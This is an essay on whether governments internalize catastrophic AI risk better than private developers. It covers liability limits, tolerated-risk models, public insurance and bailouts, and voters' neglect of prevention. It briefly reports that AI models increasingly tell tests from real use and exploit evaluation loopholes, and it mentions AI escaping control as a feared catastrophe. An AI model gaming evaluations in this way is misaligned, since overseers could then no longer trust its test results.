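# Do states internalize catastrophic AI risk better than companies do?

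## What does it mean to internalize a catastrophic risk, and why might companies fail to?

A handful of private companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many researchers fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe, by helping someone to design a biological weapon, for instance, or by escaping human control. The median respondent in a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, as Friedman reports in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). Governments can leave the companies to manage this danger, regulate them, or take the most dangerous work into public hands. One argument for public control rests on incentives, and it has four steps:

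1. A company that causes a catastrophe does not bear the full loss.
2. A state does, because it has to live with the damage to its people, its economy and its treasury.
3. Whoever bears a loss takes more care to prevent it.
4. States will therefore be more cautious with dangerous AI than companies are.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than whoever makes it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money while people who fish downstream lose their catch. To internalize a cost is to take it into account when making the decision that causes it. The factory's owner might do this because a court makes the factory pay for the damage, or because the owner cares about the river. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) classes AI's gravest risks, such as those to national security and democratic stability, as the kind of externalities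 that markets handle poorly.

### Why a company can lose less than it destroys

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. The company itself owes damages for the harm it does, but it can pay only out of what it has. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The damages it cannot pay do not deter it, and the victims bear that loss instead.

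In 2026, AI policy analyst Dean Ball considered a hypothetical case in which a malicious user carries out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. Ball took Anthropic to be worth $800 billion, so the claims would bankrupt it, and its owners would bear at most 16 percent of the loss. He concluded that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophic harm when avoiding it costs real money today. (Ball was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and announced a move to OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.) Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) later put Anthropic's value at $965 billion as of June, which raises the owners' maximum share to 19 percent but doesn't change Ball's conclusion.

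Baker (2026) quotes this example in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* but considers "little incentive" too strong. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million. Baker assumes that claims of $400 billion would be enough to ruin the company, since much of its market value is goodwill, and so puts the company's expected loss at $40 million. The $40 million figure looks too low, because shareholders in a ruined company lose the whole $800 billion, however much the victims recover. That makes the expected loss $80 million, which is still less than a sixth of society's.

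The gap between what a company spends on safety and what society would want it to spend can be proportionally smaller than the gap between their potential losses, because the first precautions usually reduce risk the most. In a version of Baker's model where each further dollar buys a smaller reduction in risk, the company spends $13.3 million on safety when society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The public still faces an expected loss of more than $100 million.

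The economist Steven Shavell published the standard analysis of the judgment-proof problem in 1986. In the simplest version, an actor spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm, where L is the loss from an accident. An actor whose assets A are smaller than L minimizes x + p(x)A. It stops adding precautions once another dollar of care reduces its own expected losses by less than a dollar, even though that dollar might still reduce the expected harm to victims by several dollars.

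*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that real companies behave this way. It also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve matters. In principle, though, a company that expects to go bankrupt after an accident could take too much care, as T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990, because it pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise have collected. This discount shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so for a rare catastrophe it is almost nothing.

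Liability rules can also limit what a developer pays. Lawyers disagree about whether AI companies should be liable for all harm their systems cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains. Responsibility may also be divided among the model's maker, the business that deployed it and the user. Under the narrower rule, a solvent developer could cause great damage and owe nothing. In the most extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes. Damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer long before the survivors were fully compensated.

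AI companies can still be made to pay for ordinary harm. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which EconoFact describes as the largest copyright settlement in history. Catastrophes can be far more expensive. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A few of the richest technology companies could survive a bill for the hurricane, but no company could pay for the pandemic.

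### A rule for when to go ahead

The share of the loss that an actor bears is only half of what it weighs. It also looks at what it stands to gain. Take an actor that must decide whether to build or release a dangerous system. With probability p the result is a catastrophe, and otherwise the system works. Let B be the benefit to society if it works and b the share of that benefit that the actor captures. Let T be the gain at rivals' expense, meaning the part of the actor's prize that it takes from competitors and that adds nothing to total welfare. Let L be the loss to society in a catastrophe and c the share of it that the actor bears. An actor that weighs gains and losses by their expected size will proceed if

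(1 − p)(bB + T) > p·cL

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)·cL gives the odds of catastrophe that the actor will accept:

p / (1 − p) < (bB + T) / (cL)

An actor's tolerated risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still expects to gain from going ahead. If all goes well, society gains B, and the actor receives a share b of that benefit plus T taken from its rivals. If catastrophe occurs, society loses L, and the actor bears a share c of that loss. The actor's tolerated risk is therefore (bB + T) / (bB + T + cL). Society as a whole receives all of the benefit and bears all of the loss, and what one rival takes from another cancels out, so its tolerated risk is B / (B + L). The actor tolerates more risk than society would whenever b + T/B is larger than c.

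A company with a small c is therefore not necessarily reckless. If it bears 16 percent of the loss, captures 16 percent of the benefit, and has nothing to win from rivals, it will accept the same risks that society would. If it captures a smaller share of the benefit, it will be too cautious. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only a few percent of the value their innovations create, while most of the rest goes to customers. That is an average over many industries and years, and a developer that came to dominate the AI market might keep far more. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability for AI partly because negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

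With Ball's company and cyberattack, cL is $800 billion. Suppose the model would bring society $500 billion of benefit, of which the company would keep 5 percent, or $25 billion. Society would then tolerate a risk of about 9 percent, but the company would tolerate only 3 percent. If success also brought the company $100 billion of business from its competitors, it would tolerate 13.5 percent, even though nobody else would gain. In this example, the company would tolerate more risk than society once the business it took from competitors exceeded $55 billion, which is small compared with the value of the leading developers.

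The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. A company that has lost everything can lose nothing more, so c shrinks as L grows. If the possible loss rises from $5 trillion to $50 trillion, the risk society would tolerate falls from 9 percent to 1 percent, while the company's limit stays at 3 percent even with no prize to take from rivals. This company would be more cautious than society about losses below $16 trillion, the estimated cost of the pandemic to the United States, and less cautious about larger ones.

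Deciding how much to spend on safety is different from deciding whether to go ahead. Cutting the risk by one percentage point protects both the actor's gain and its own share of the loss. For the company in the first example, that is worth one percent of $825 billion, or $8.25 billion. For society, it is worth one percent of $5.5 trillion, or $55 billion. A company can therefore be too slow to launch a product and still spend too little on making it safe. Receiving only a small share of the gain makes it less willing to launch, and bearing only a small share of the loss offsets this by making it more willing, but both reduce its incentive to spend on safety. Ball and Baker are both discussing safety spending, where the judgment-proof problem leads companies to spend too little even without competition.

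### What the largest AI developers could pay

The best evidence against treating judgment-proofness as the main problem comes from Trout, who had earlier argued the opposite. Trout asked whether leading AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could: each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups could not. OpenAI, worth $300 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic, worth about $60 billion, fell in between, since they were losing money and would have had to ask investors for more. Trout admits to surprise at the conclusion that judgment-proofness is not the industry's most serious distortion. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.)

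The finding concerns a $20 billion bill, and Ball's cyberattack would cost 250 times as much. Trout accepts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that a large enough catastrophe would leave AI companies unable to pay. The two claims are compatible because the biggest developers have enough to lose when an accident is on the scale of a major hurricane or a bad software outage, but not when it is the kind of disaster that makes people consider state control.

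Trout's list of worse distortions is useful all the same, because most of them have little to do with how much money a company has:

- Developers are racing for a market that they expect to be enormous. In the decision rule this is T, and it also makes delay expensive, which discourages any precaution that takes time.
- Safety research leaks. The developer that pays for it bears the full cost, while competitors copy the results.
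- A serious accident would hurt the whole industry, as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979. Each developer would like the others to pay for preventing one.
- Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters, and the one most willing to race is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

Customers push developers to fix some failures without any help from the courts. They notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a developer that fixes the problem wins business. They have much less reason to reward a developer for avoiding a disaster that has never happened and would mostly strike strangers. Trout sees signs of neglect in reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and in OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. These episodes fit the theory, but we can't tell from them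 which distortion was responsible, because a judgment-proof company and a solvent one racing its competitors would both skimp on tests.

Competition also reduces what an actor achieves by holding back. If a rival will build the same system anyway, refusing to build it removes only part of the danger, so only that part of the loss counts in the decision. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes this point. In remarks that Friedman quotes, for example, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, describes holding back on AI and humanoid robots because he feared the consequences, then deciding that they were coming regardless and that it was better to take part.

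Governments could make companies bear more of the loss without taking over their work. Friedman proposes that when one leading AI company cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest in proportion to the risk each creates, which would also give them a reason to watch one another. Trout would have them insure each other through a jointly owned insurer. Either scheme would raise c, but not to 1, since $20 billion of cover is 0.4 percent of Ball's $5 trillion, and companies would still be rewarded for getting ahead. A fair comparison would therefore set states against companies under the best liability law available, as well as against companies as they are.

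### Who does the deciding

Trout asks whether Musk or Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, would act much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. Trout suspects they would not. The simple model counts only the money a company has now, leaving out its future profits and everything the people in charge want besides money. Some of those people may care a great deal about what happens to strangers, which is another way to internalize a risk.

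Like a company, a state is not a single decision-maker. Here, "state" means the lasting legal body with its treasury, which corresponds to the company. The government is the people running the state now, who correspond to the executives, and the leader is the individual who decides, as a chief executive does. Citizens are the closest match to shareholders because they fund the state and, in a democracy, can replace the people running it. The match is loose because shareholders can sell their shares and have their losses capped by limited liability, while citizens can seldom leave so easily and may lose far more than an investment.

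Each of these has a different b, c and T, and the choice depends on the values for whoever makes it. So even if a state bears the full loss, it won't necessarily be more cautious. Its treasury may stand to lose trillions while the leader who takes the gamble risks only a job. Similarly, a salaried executive can win a large bonus on a bet that ruins the company's shareholders.

Decision-makers internalize very little of the risk of extinction, even though they would die too. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), grants that destroying the world is bad for whoever does it, but thinks that people weigh their own death far less than they ought to weigh the deaths of eight billion others and the end of all future civilization. AI Impacts similarly concludes that a person can find a small chance of dying worth accepting for a large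 enough personal reward. This reasoning applies to a president as much as to a company founder.

### Bearing a risk and knowing its size

Everything so far takes p as known. An actor that bears the whole loss and captures the whole benefit will still choose badly if it has the probability wrong, and having a lot to lose doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In the 1970s, Trout writes, insurers expected about one serious nuclear incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report put the figure at one in 20,000. Only the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude. If they were right, anyone who relied on the report was running about fifty times the stated risk. One case proves little, and Trout has a professional interest in insurance, but the example suggests that having money at stake can improve an estimate, as long as those who stand to lose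 make it themselves.

The risk is harder to estimate with AI, and much of what is known about it comes from the developers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is difficult to assess. Tests before release have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the dependence on developers for information disturbing and calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects.

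Cyber insurance shows how liability can backfire. Trout reports that after some attacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, to avoid creating evidence of its negligence. This reduced the company's legal exposure but also kept it from learning what had gone wrong.

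## Do governments pay for catastrophes, and does paying make them careful?

A government usually pays for a catastrophe, even one it didn't cause. Its fiscal exposure is the potential cost to the treasury of relief, rescues, compensation and lost tax. Unlike a ruined company, a state cannot close. Its people still need hospitals and housing after the disaster, and it can tax them for decades to pay for both. Rosenthal (2007), in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, points out that taxpayers back an essentially unlimited liability.

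### What treasuries have paid

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Japanese state provided money because the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not pay the full cost alone. Japanese law set no limit on TEPCO's liability but required only 120 billion yen of cover for the site. In December 2023 the government put the cost of compensation, decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the reactors at 23.4 trillion yen, or roughly $160 billion. The state set up a public fund that gives TEPCO interest-free advances of up to 15.4 trillion yen in total. In 2012 the fund also bought a majority of the company's voting shares for 1 trillion yen. By 2024 TEPCO had paid around 11 trillion yen in compensation and related costs, nearly all of it advanced by the state.

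The state plans to get most of this back. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators make yearly repayments, electricity customers contribute through their bills, and the government hopes to recover the cost of decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. The treasury still bears the interest, the cost of storing contaminated soil and the risk that the repayments fall short. The state was financially exposed in 2011, since nobody else could have paid. But a state can pass on its costs in ways a company can't, because no company can make its competitors' customers pay part of its bill.

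The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set out in advance who would pay for a nuclear accident in the United States. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the owners of all the country's reactors jointly cover about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised each reactor's maximum contribution to about $158 million, which brings the owners' layer close to $15 billion. Fukushima cost about $105 billion, excluding the dismantling of the reactors, which the act does not insure. The two private layers would cover about 15 percent of a bill that size.

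The government's part is less firm than the other two. Above the cap, the owner owes the public nothing. The act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims but fixes no amount, so they could bear part of the loss. According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), when the cap was about $660 million, a court would have divided the available money among the victims in proportion to their losses, as in a bankruptcy, if the damage had exceeded the cap. A state can therefore limit its exposure by declining to pay, though it would have to do so in front of voters who had just seen the accident.

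The coronavirus pandemic cost the US government far more. Six relief laws passed in 2020 and 2021 provided about $4.6 trillion, according to the Government Accountability Office. That is nearly five times what Anthropic was worth in June 2026, but only 29 percent of the $16 trillion that the pandemic cost the United States, by the estimate Friedman cites. More than half of that estimate is a value placed on early deaths and damaged health, which the government doesn't have to pay for. So even a government that spends this much leaves most of the loss with the people who suffered it.

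Some disasters could be too large for a state to pay for, too. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, expects the worst cross-border harms from AI to exceed what any single state could regulate or remedy. A government that cannot pay its debts can default or let inflation shrink them, leaving its lenders and savers with the loss. Still, the richest states can pay for disasters dozens of times larger than the $20 billion that Trout used to test the leading developers.

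### A stake in the whole economy

The economist Mancur Olson gave a more general reason to expect states to be careful. Bandits who pass through a village take everything, because the next gang would get whatever they left. A bandit who settles there and taxes the village has a reason to protect it, because his future income depends on the villagers having something to tax. Olson called this an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a society large enough that its holder gains noticeably when the whole society prospers and loses when it suffers.

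The idea fits neatly into the decision rule. Suppose a treasury collects a share s of all income. If a dangerous AI system works, the treasury gains sB in tax, and if the system causes a catastrophe, the treasury loses sL. Both b and c are then equal to s. With nothing to win from rivals, its tolerated risk is

sB / (sB + sL) = B / (B + L)

which is exactly society's. The tax share cancels out, so a treasury that collects 10 percent of income and one that collects 50 percent would accept the same gambles. A company has no such guarantee, since its b and c match only by luck.

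The incentive is worse for safety spending, because the treasury pays the whole cost of a precaution but recovers only a share s of the loss it prevents. Martin McGuire and Olson showed in 1996 that a self-interested ruler stops spending on public goods when the last dollar adds 1/s dollars to national income. American governments at all levels collect about a quarter of national income. A treasury with that share would stop adding precautions once another dollar prevented less than $4 of expected loss, even though more precautions would benefit society as long as each dollar prevented more than $1. McGuire and Olson found that a ruling majority does better than a lone ruler because its members have their own wages and profits to protect as well as tax revenue.

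Having to pay for relief makes a treasury more careful. The model in the earlier example would bring society $500 billion if it works and cost $5 trillion if it fails. A treasury with s = 0.25 would gain $125 billion or lose $1.25 trillion in tax, so it tolerates a 9 percent risk of failure, as society does. If it also had to pay $1 trillion in relief after a failure, it would lose $2.25 trillion in total and tolerate a risk of only about 5 percent. If success also brought it $100 billion taken from other countries, its limit would return to 9 percent. Because a treasury cannot go bankrupt in the way a company can, its limit keeps falling as the possible catastrophe grows. For a $50 trillion catastrophe, it would tolerate a risk of less than 1 percent, while the company's limit would still be 3 percent.

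This is a good argument for states if someone actually runs the government like a business. It also assumes that lost tax revenue is a fair measure of lost welfare, which is true for factories but not for lives. A death costs the treasury only the tax the person would have paid, minus any pension and medical care they would have received, so the death of a retired person can save it money.

### Insuring AI at public expense

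Companies have less reason to take care to avoid a catastrophe if the state will pay for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that governments face this problem with AI whatever they announce, because they cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. In effect, they already insure AI developers for free. The paper proposes that governments make this insurance explicit and charge each developer according to the risk it creates.

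The agency in charge would find it hard to set the price because it would know much less about each developer's systems than the developer does. The paper acknowledges that existing public schemes, such as those for terrorism and nuclear power, price risk only crudely.

Dubin and Rothwell's study of American reactors suggests that utilities adopt safety measures sooner if doing so lowers what they would owe for an accident, and that the size of the charge matters less. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators ordered utilities to install better control-room displays and emergency systems but set no common deadline. Dubin and Rothwell modeled when a profit-seeking utility would install them, assuming that the equipment cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 percent and became cheaper with time. If an accident anywhere in the industry would cost the utility $5 million,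 it waited 3.8 years. Raising that charge to $65 million brought the date forward by less than three months. But when installing the equipment would cut the $65 million charge by 30 percent, the utility waited only 1.65 years. These results come from a model, not from observations of real utilities, but they have a simple explanation. A utility has little to gain from making its own reactor safer if it owes the same amount either way.

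Several proposals from 2026 try to keep developers' money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* would copy the layers of the Price-Anderson Act, with private insurers and the industry paying first and the government covering only what exceeds their limits. It argues that promising coverage in advance lets the government ask for something in return, and that the nuclear scheme has earned the treasury a modest net income. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, favors a jointly owned insurer, as Trout does, and expects it to enforce standards and review incidents because its members' money would be at risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the federal government to have the most severe AI risks priced before any disaster, as it has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

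Insurers are meanwhile pulling back from covering AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats this as a reason for public action because a healthy insurance market would speed up the use of AI. That is a different aim from preventing catastrophes, and a public guarantee designed to speed up adoption could easily make catastrophes more likely. Tran asks why public money should underwrite private technological risk when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

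Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting free public help "charity hazard." It requires a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry that the government thinks it cannot do without. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they fear. Cheap loans or generous government contracts would have a similar effect to a bailout. Developers would have less reason to be careless if they expected an accident to bring harsh regulation instead.

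People argued publicly about the second condition in late 2025. In an interview recorded on October 17 for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that once something becomes big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort". On October 27, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to makers of electrical equipment. In early November, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment in data centers.

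According to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout, and Altman wrote within hours that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. Officials told reporters that they were not considering a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Even so, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren described a familiar pattern in which companies take on debt, make risky bets and then demand rescue so that the economy does not crash. In a January 2026 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to let the public absorb the cost of failure. Albergotti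 (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, saw no parallel with the banks, because technology companies fail all the time and none is too big to fail.

The guarantee eventually came from the chipmaker Nvidia. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reported in August 2026 that the company had cut its proposed commitment to an OpenAI project in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) put the final figure at $105 billion. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia limited its potential losses and got something in return for taking the risk, which is roughly what the insurance proposals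 ask governments to do.

In October 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that become insolvent by investing in them. The resolution is nonbinding and would not change existing laws on bankruptcy or federal aid (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Even a binding law would not rule out rescues, because Congress could repeal it during a financial panic.

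All of these episodes concern companies that might be unable to repay their loans, which is very different from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. They are relevant because a developer that the government cannot allow to fail would bear less of the loss from either. The state's exposure would then reduce the company's c without necessarily making anyone in government more careful.

### From the bill to the decision

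In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that making governments pay for harm does not necessarily make them careful. The usual argument for making them pay is based on how companies respond. A factory that must pay for $1,000 of pollution damage will keep polluting only if that is worth more than $1,000 to its owners, because every dollar comes out of their profits. Officials do not own the treasury, so a $1,000 bill leaves them no poorer. Levinson wrote that government "cares not about dollars, only about votes", so a bill affects its conduct only if paying it loses or wins support.

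In one of Levinson's examples, which Rosenthal reproduces, a town of ten citizens considers a rule that would benefit six of them by $2,000 each and cost the other four $4,000 each. The total cost of $16,000 exceeds the total benefit of $12,000, so the town would be better off without the rule. If the town must compensate the losers in full and divides the bill equally, each citizen pays $1,600. The six still come out $400 ahead, and they are a majority, so the rule passes even though the town pays for all the harm and is worse off overall.

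| | Without compensation | With full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six who benefit | +$2,000 | +$400 |
| Each of the four who lose | −$4,000 | −$1,600 |
| Whole town | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |

Compensation also cuts each opponent's loss by more than half. Levinson therefore thought that paying victims could make harmful policies more common, because the people with the most reason to resist them would resist less. The example assumes that the majority escapes the harm, which would not be true of a catastrophe that struck everyone. But an AI disaster might fall mainly on one region, or on people in other countries, while the economic gains went to a much larger group of voters.

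Levinson also found that the usual argument treats harms and benefits inconsistently. It assumes that officials ignore harm to citizens unless the treasury has to pay for it, but count benefits to citizens even when the treasury receives nothing for them. If officials noticed only money, a government that had to pay for all the harm it did would build hardly any roads, because drivers do not pay it for the time they save. If officials respond to benefits that never reach the treasury, they should also respond to harm that the treasury does not pay for.

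This is a problem for the claim that fiscal exposure makes states careful with AI. If officials look only at the budget, they will care about a catastrophe's cost in relief and lost tax, but they will also undervalue a medical breakthrough that brings in little revenue. If they instead look at what happens to voters, they already have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, and the cost to the treasury adds to that reason only if voters care about it too.

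Rosenthal accepts Levinson's premise that governments respond to political incentives, but argues that paying damages still makes them more careful. Politicians want to win the next election, and public money is one of the main things they can offer voters. A government that has to pay damages must raise taxes, borrow or cut something its supporters want, and each of these hurts it politically. The payments earn little loyalty, because victims regard the money as theirs by right. Politicians should therefore be willing to spend something on preventing losses, so that they have more left to spend as they like.

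Rosenthal based the theory partly on experience as a senior official in Chicago's city government. Rosenthal agreed with Levinson that governments respond to votes, but thought the city would not have employed risk managers and a legal department that fought claims vigorously if paying damages made no difference to it. The main evidence for the theory is that legislatures regularly pass laws to shield governments from damages, which they would have no reason to do if they were indifferent to paying.

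This evidence shows that politicians dislike paying, but it is much weaker evidence that they prevent harm. Risk managers may make a city safer, but a city also saves money when its lawyers defeat a valid claim, which does nothing to reduce the harm. Governments can also block many such claims at once by law. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for damages only where it has consented, and it has not consented to suits over discretionary policy decisions. Disaster relief and lost tax revenue are harder to avoid, so these costs are more likely than damages to make a government careful.

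Rosenthal also recalls deleting from the city's legal briefs the argument that heavy liability might lead it to give up policing or firefighting. A company might leave a business that had become too expensive, but no politician would propose ending those services. If that is right, liability may lead a government to carry out an activity more safely without affecting whether it carries it out at all. A government that had come to see advanced AI as a basic public duty could spend heavily on precautions and still build a system that was too dangerous to build.

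### Small towns and large states

Paying probably does make one kind of government careful, the American suburb or small town. Serkin (2006), in *Big Differences for Small Governments*, argues that these governments respond to costs much as companies do. Most of their revenue comes from property taxes, and homeowners dominate their elections. A homeowner who votes for a wasteful policy soon sees a higher tax bill or a lower house price, so the people who choose a policy are largely the ones who pay for it and live with its effects.

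These governments may even be too careful. A judgment of $500,000 could ruin a small town's budget, so fear of one can stop the town from passing a rule that would do more good than harm. Serkin therefore proposes that towns pay less than full compensation. Serkin also notes that towns are careless about damage outside their borders, and proposes that they pay each other for it. Rosenthal doubts that towns' incentives are so well aligned, since many voters do not own property and few owners would notice a change in its value.

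Most bills cost each person far less when a national government pays them than when a town does. A $500,000 bill costs each person $100 in a town of 5,000, but a small fraction of a cent across the whole United States. A catastrophe would be expensive even when spread nationally, since $1 trillion of relief would cost about $3,000 per American. The direct connection that Serkin describes would still be missing, because national taxes come from many sources, large interest groups have more influence than they do in a suburb, and voters cannot easily tell which policy raised the bill.

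### Who gets the bill

Borrowing weakens the connection further. Suppose a government borrows $1 trillion for disaster relief at 4 percent interest and never repays the principal. It owes $40 billion a year in interest, about half of one percent of current US federal spending. A president who served four more years would have to find $160 billion and could leave the rest to successors and, eventually, to people who were children at the time of the disaster. Rosenthal replies that borrowing only postpones the cost and adds interest to it. This is true for the state, but the politicians in Rosenthal's account are trying to win the next election. Borrowing lets a state pay for a disaster that would bankrupt any company, and it can also spare the people in office most of the cost.

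Companies can pass on costs too, but regulators can limit how much a utility passes on, whereas no regulator stops a national government from passing its losses on to taxpayers. Dubin and Rothwell warn that the more of an accident's cost a utility can charge to its customers, the less reason it has to prevent one. After Three Mile Island, regulators refused for years to let the plant's owner do this freely. They took the plant out of the assets on which the company could earn a return, and customers did not have to contribute to the cleanup of the damaged reactor, estimated at $1 billion, until the undamaged reactor beside it had restarted in 1985. Dubin and Rothwell observe that the accident may have cost the owner more than it cost the public.

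Because government agencies have separate budgets, the agency that causes a disaster may not pay for it. If an energy or defense department ran a national AI project that caused a disaster, the money for relief would come from the emergency agency's budget, the health department's and new borrowing. Even court-ordered damages usually don't come out of the responsible agency's budget. In the United States, the Treasury pays most of them from a standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund.

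Nuclear waste shows how long such an arrangement can last. The US Department of Energy signed contracts to start collecting spent fuel from power companies by January 1998, in exchange for fees. It had nowhere to put the fuel and never began. The companies sued and won, and the Judgment Fund has paid them more than $10 billion. Despite these payments, the government still has no permanent storage site. It stopped work on its chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, around 2010, after years of opposition from the state's politicians. Opening the site would have caused an immediate political backlash against people in office, while the damages came out of a fund that few voters have heard of.

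Congress could make the office making a decision budget for its possible cost in advance. It did this for lending in 1990 with a law that requires federal agencies to budget for the expected losses on a loan guarantee when they grant it. An agency that wants to back a riskier borrower must therefore give up more of its budget. The law does not charge an agency for the risk that its own projects will cause a catastrophe.

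## Do voters reward leaders for preventing disasters?

If Levinson is right that governments care about votes rather than dollars, elections might make them careful even if costs to the treasury do not. Voters live in the country that a catastrophe would damage, so they have good reason to reelect a government that prevents one and vote out a government that lets one happen. Political scientists call it retrospective voting when people judge a government by results they have already seen. Voters don't need to understand nuclear reactors or machine learning to do this, as long as they can tell whether things have gone well.

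Prevention is harder for voters to judge this way than most of what governments do. They may not notice a successful precaution, because nothing happens when it works. They may also credit the wrong people, since the president who strengthened a levee may have left office years before a flood tests it. And although voters can remove a government over a flood or a banking crisis, they couldn't do so after a catastrophe that killed most of them or put an end to elections.

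Even attentive voters give a leader only a small reward for reducing a rare risk. Suppose a president has an even chance of reelection if all goes well and no chance after a catastrophe. Cutting the risk of catastrophe during the term from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the president's chance of reelection from 47.5 to 49.5 percent. If the precautions slow the economy enough to lower that chance by more than two percentage points, the president is more likely to win without them. There is still a 95 percent chance that no catastrophe happens without the precautions, and voters would then have no way to tell that they had been in more danger.

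### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters in the United States reward prevention. They combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and a database of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. Relief spending was money the government spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending covered flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. For each election, they totaled the previous three years of spending and tested whether the president's party did better where spending had been higher. They compared each county with its own record in other elections, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the result, and also allowed for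 national swings.

Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief.

Federal budgets fit these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The gap also grew. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on preparedness. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 per person on relief and $0.53 on preparedness, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

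Healy and Malhotra estimated the cost of this neglect by looking at how damage changed in counties that had received more preparedness money. They found that an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending nationwide prevented about $49 million of damage in the next election cycle, or about $7 for each dollar. Projects such as levees last longer than that, so the researchers added the savings from later years, assuming that projects lose 6 percent of their value a year and discounting future savings at 4 percent. This brought the total to about $15 for each dollar, with a margin of error from about $3 to $27. The next project would probably save less than this average, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. Still, even a return of $3 on each dollar would make preparedness a good investment for the public, but presidents had no electoral reason to fund it.

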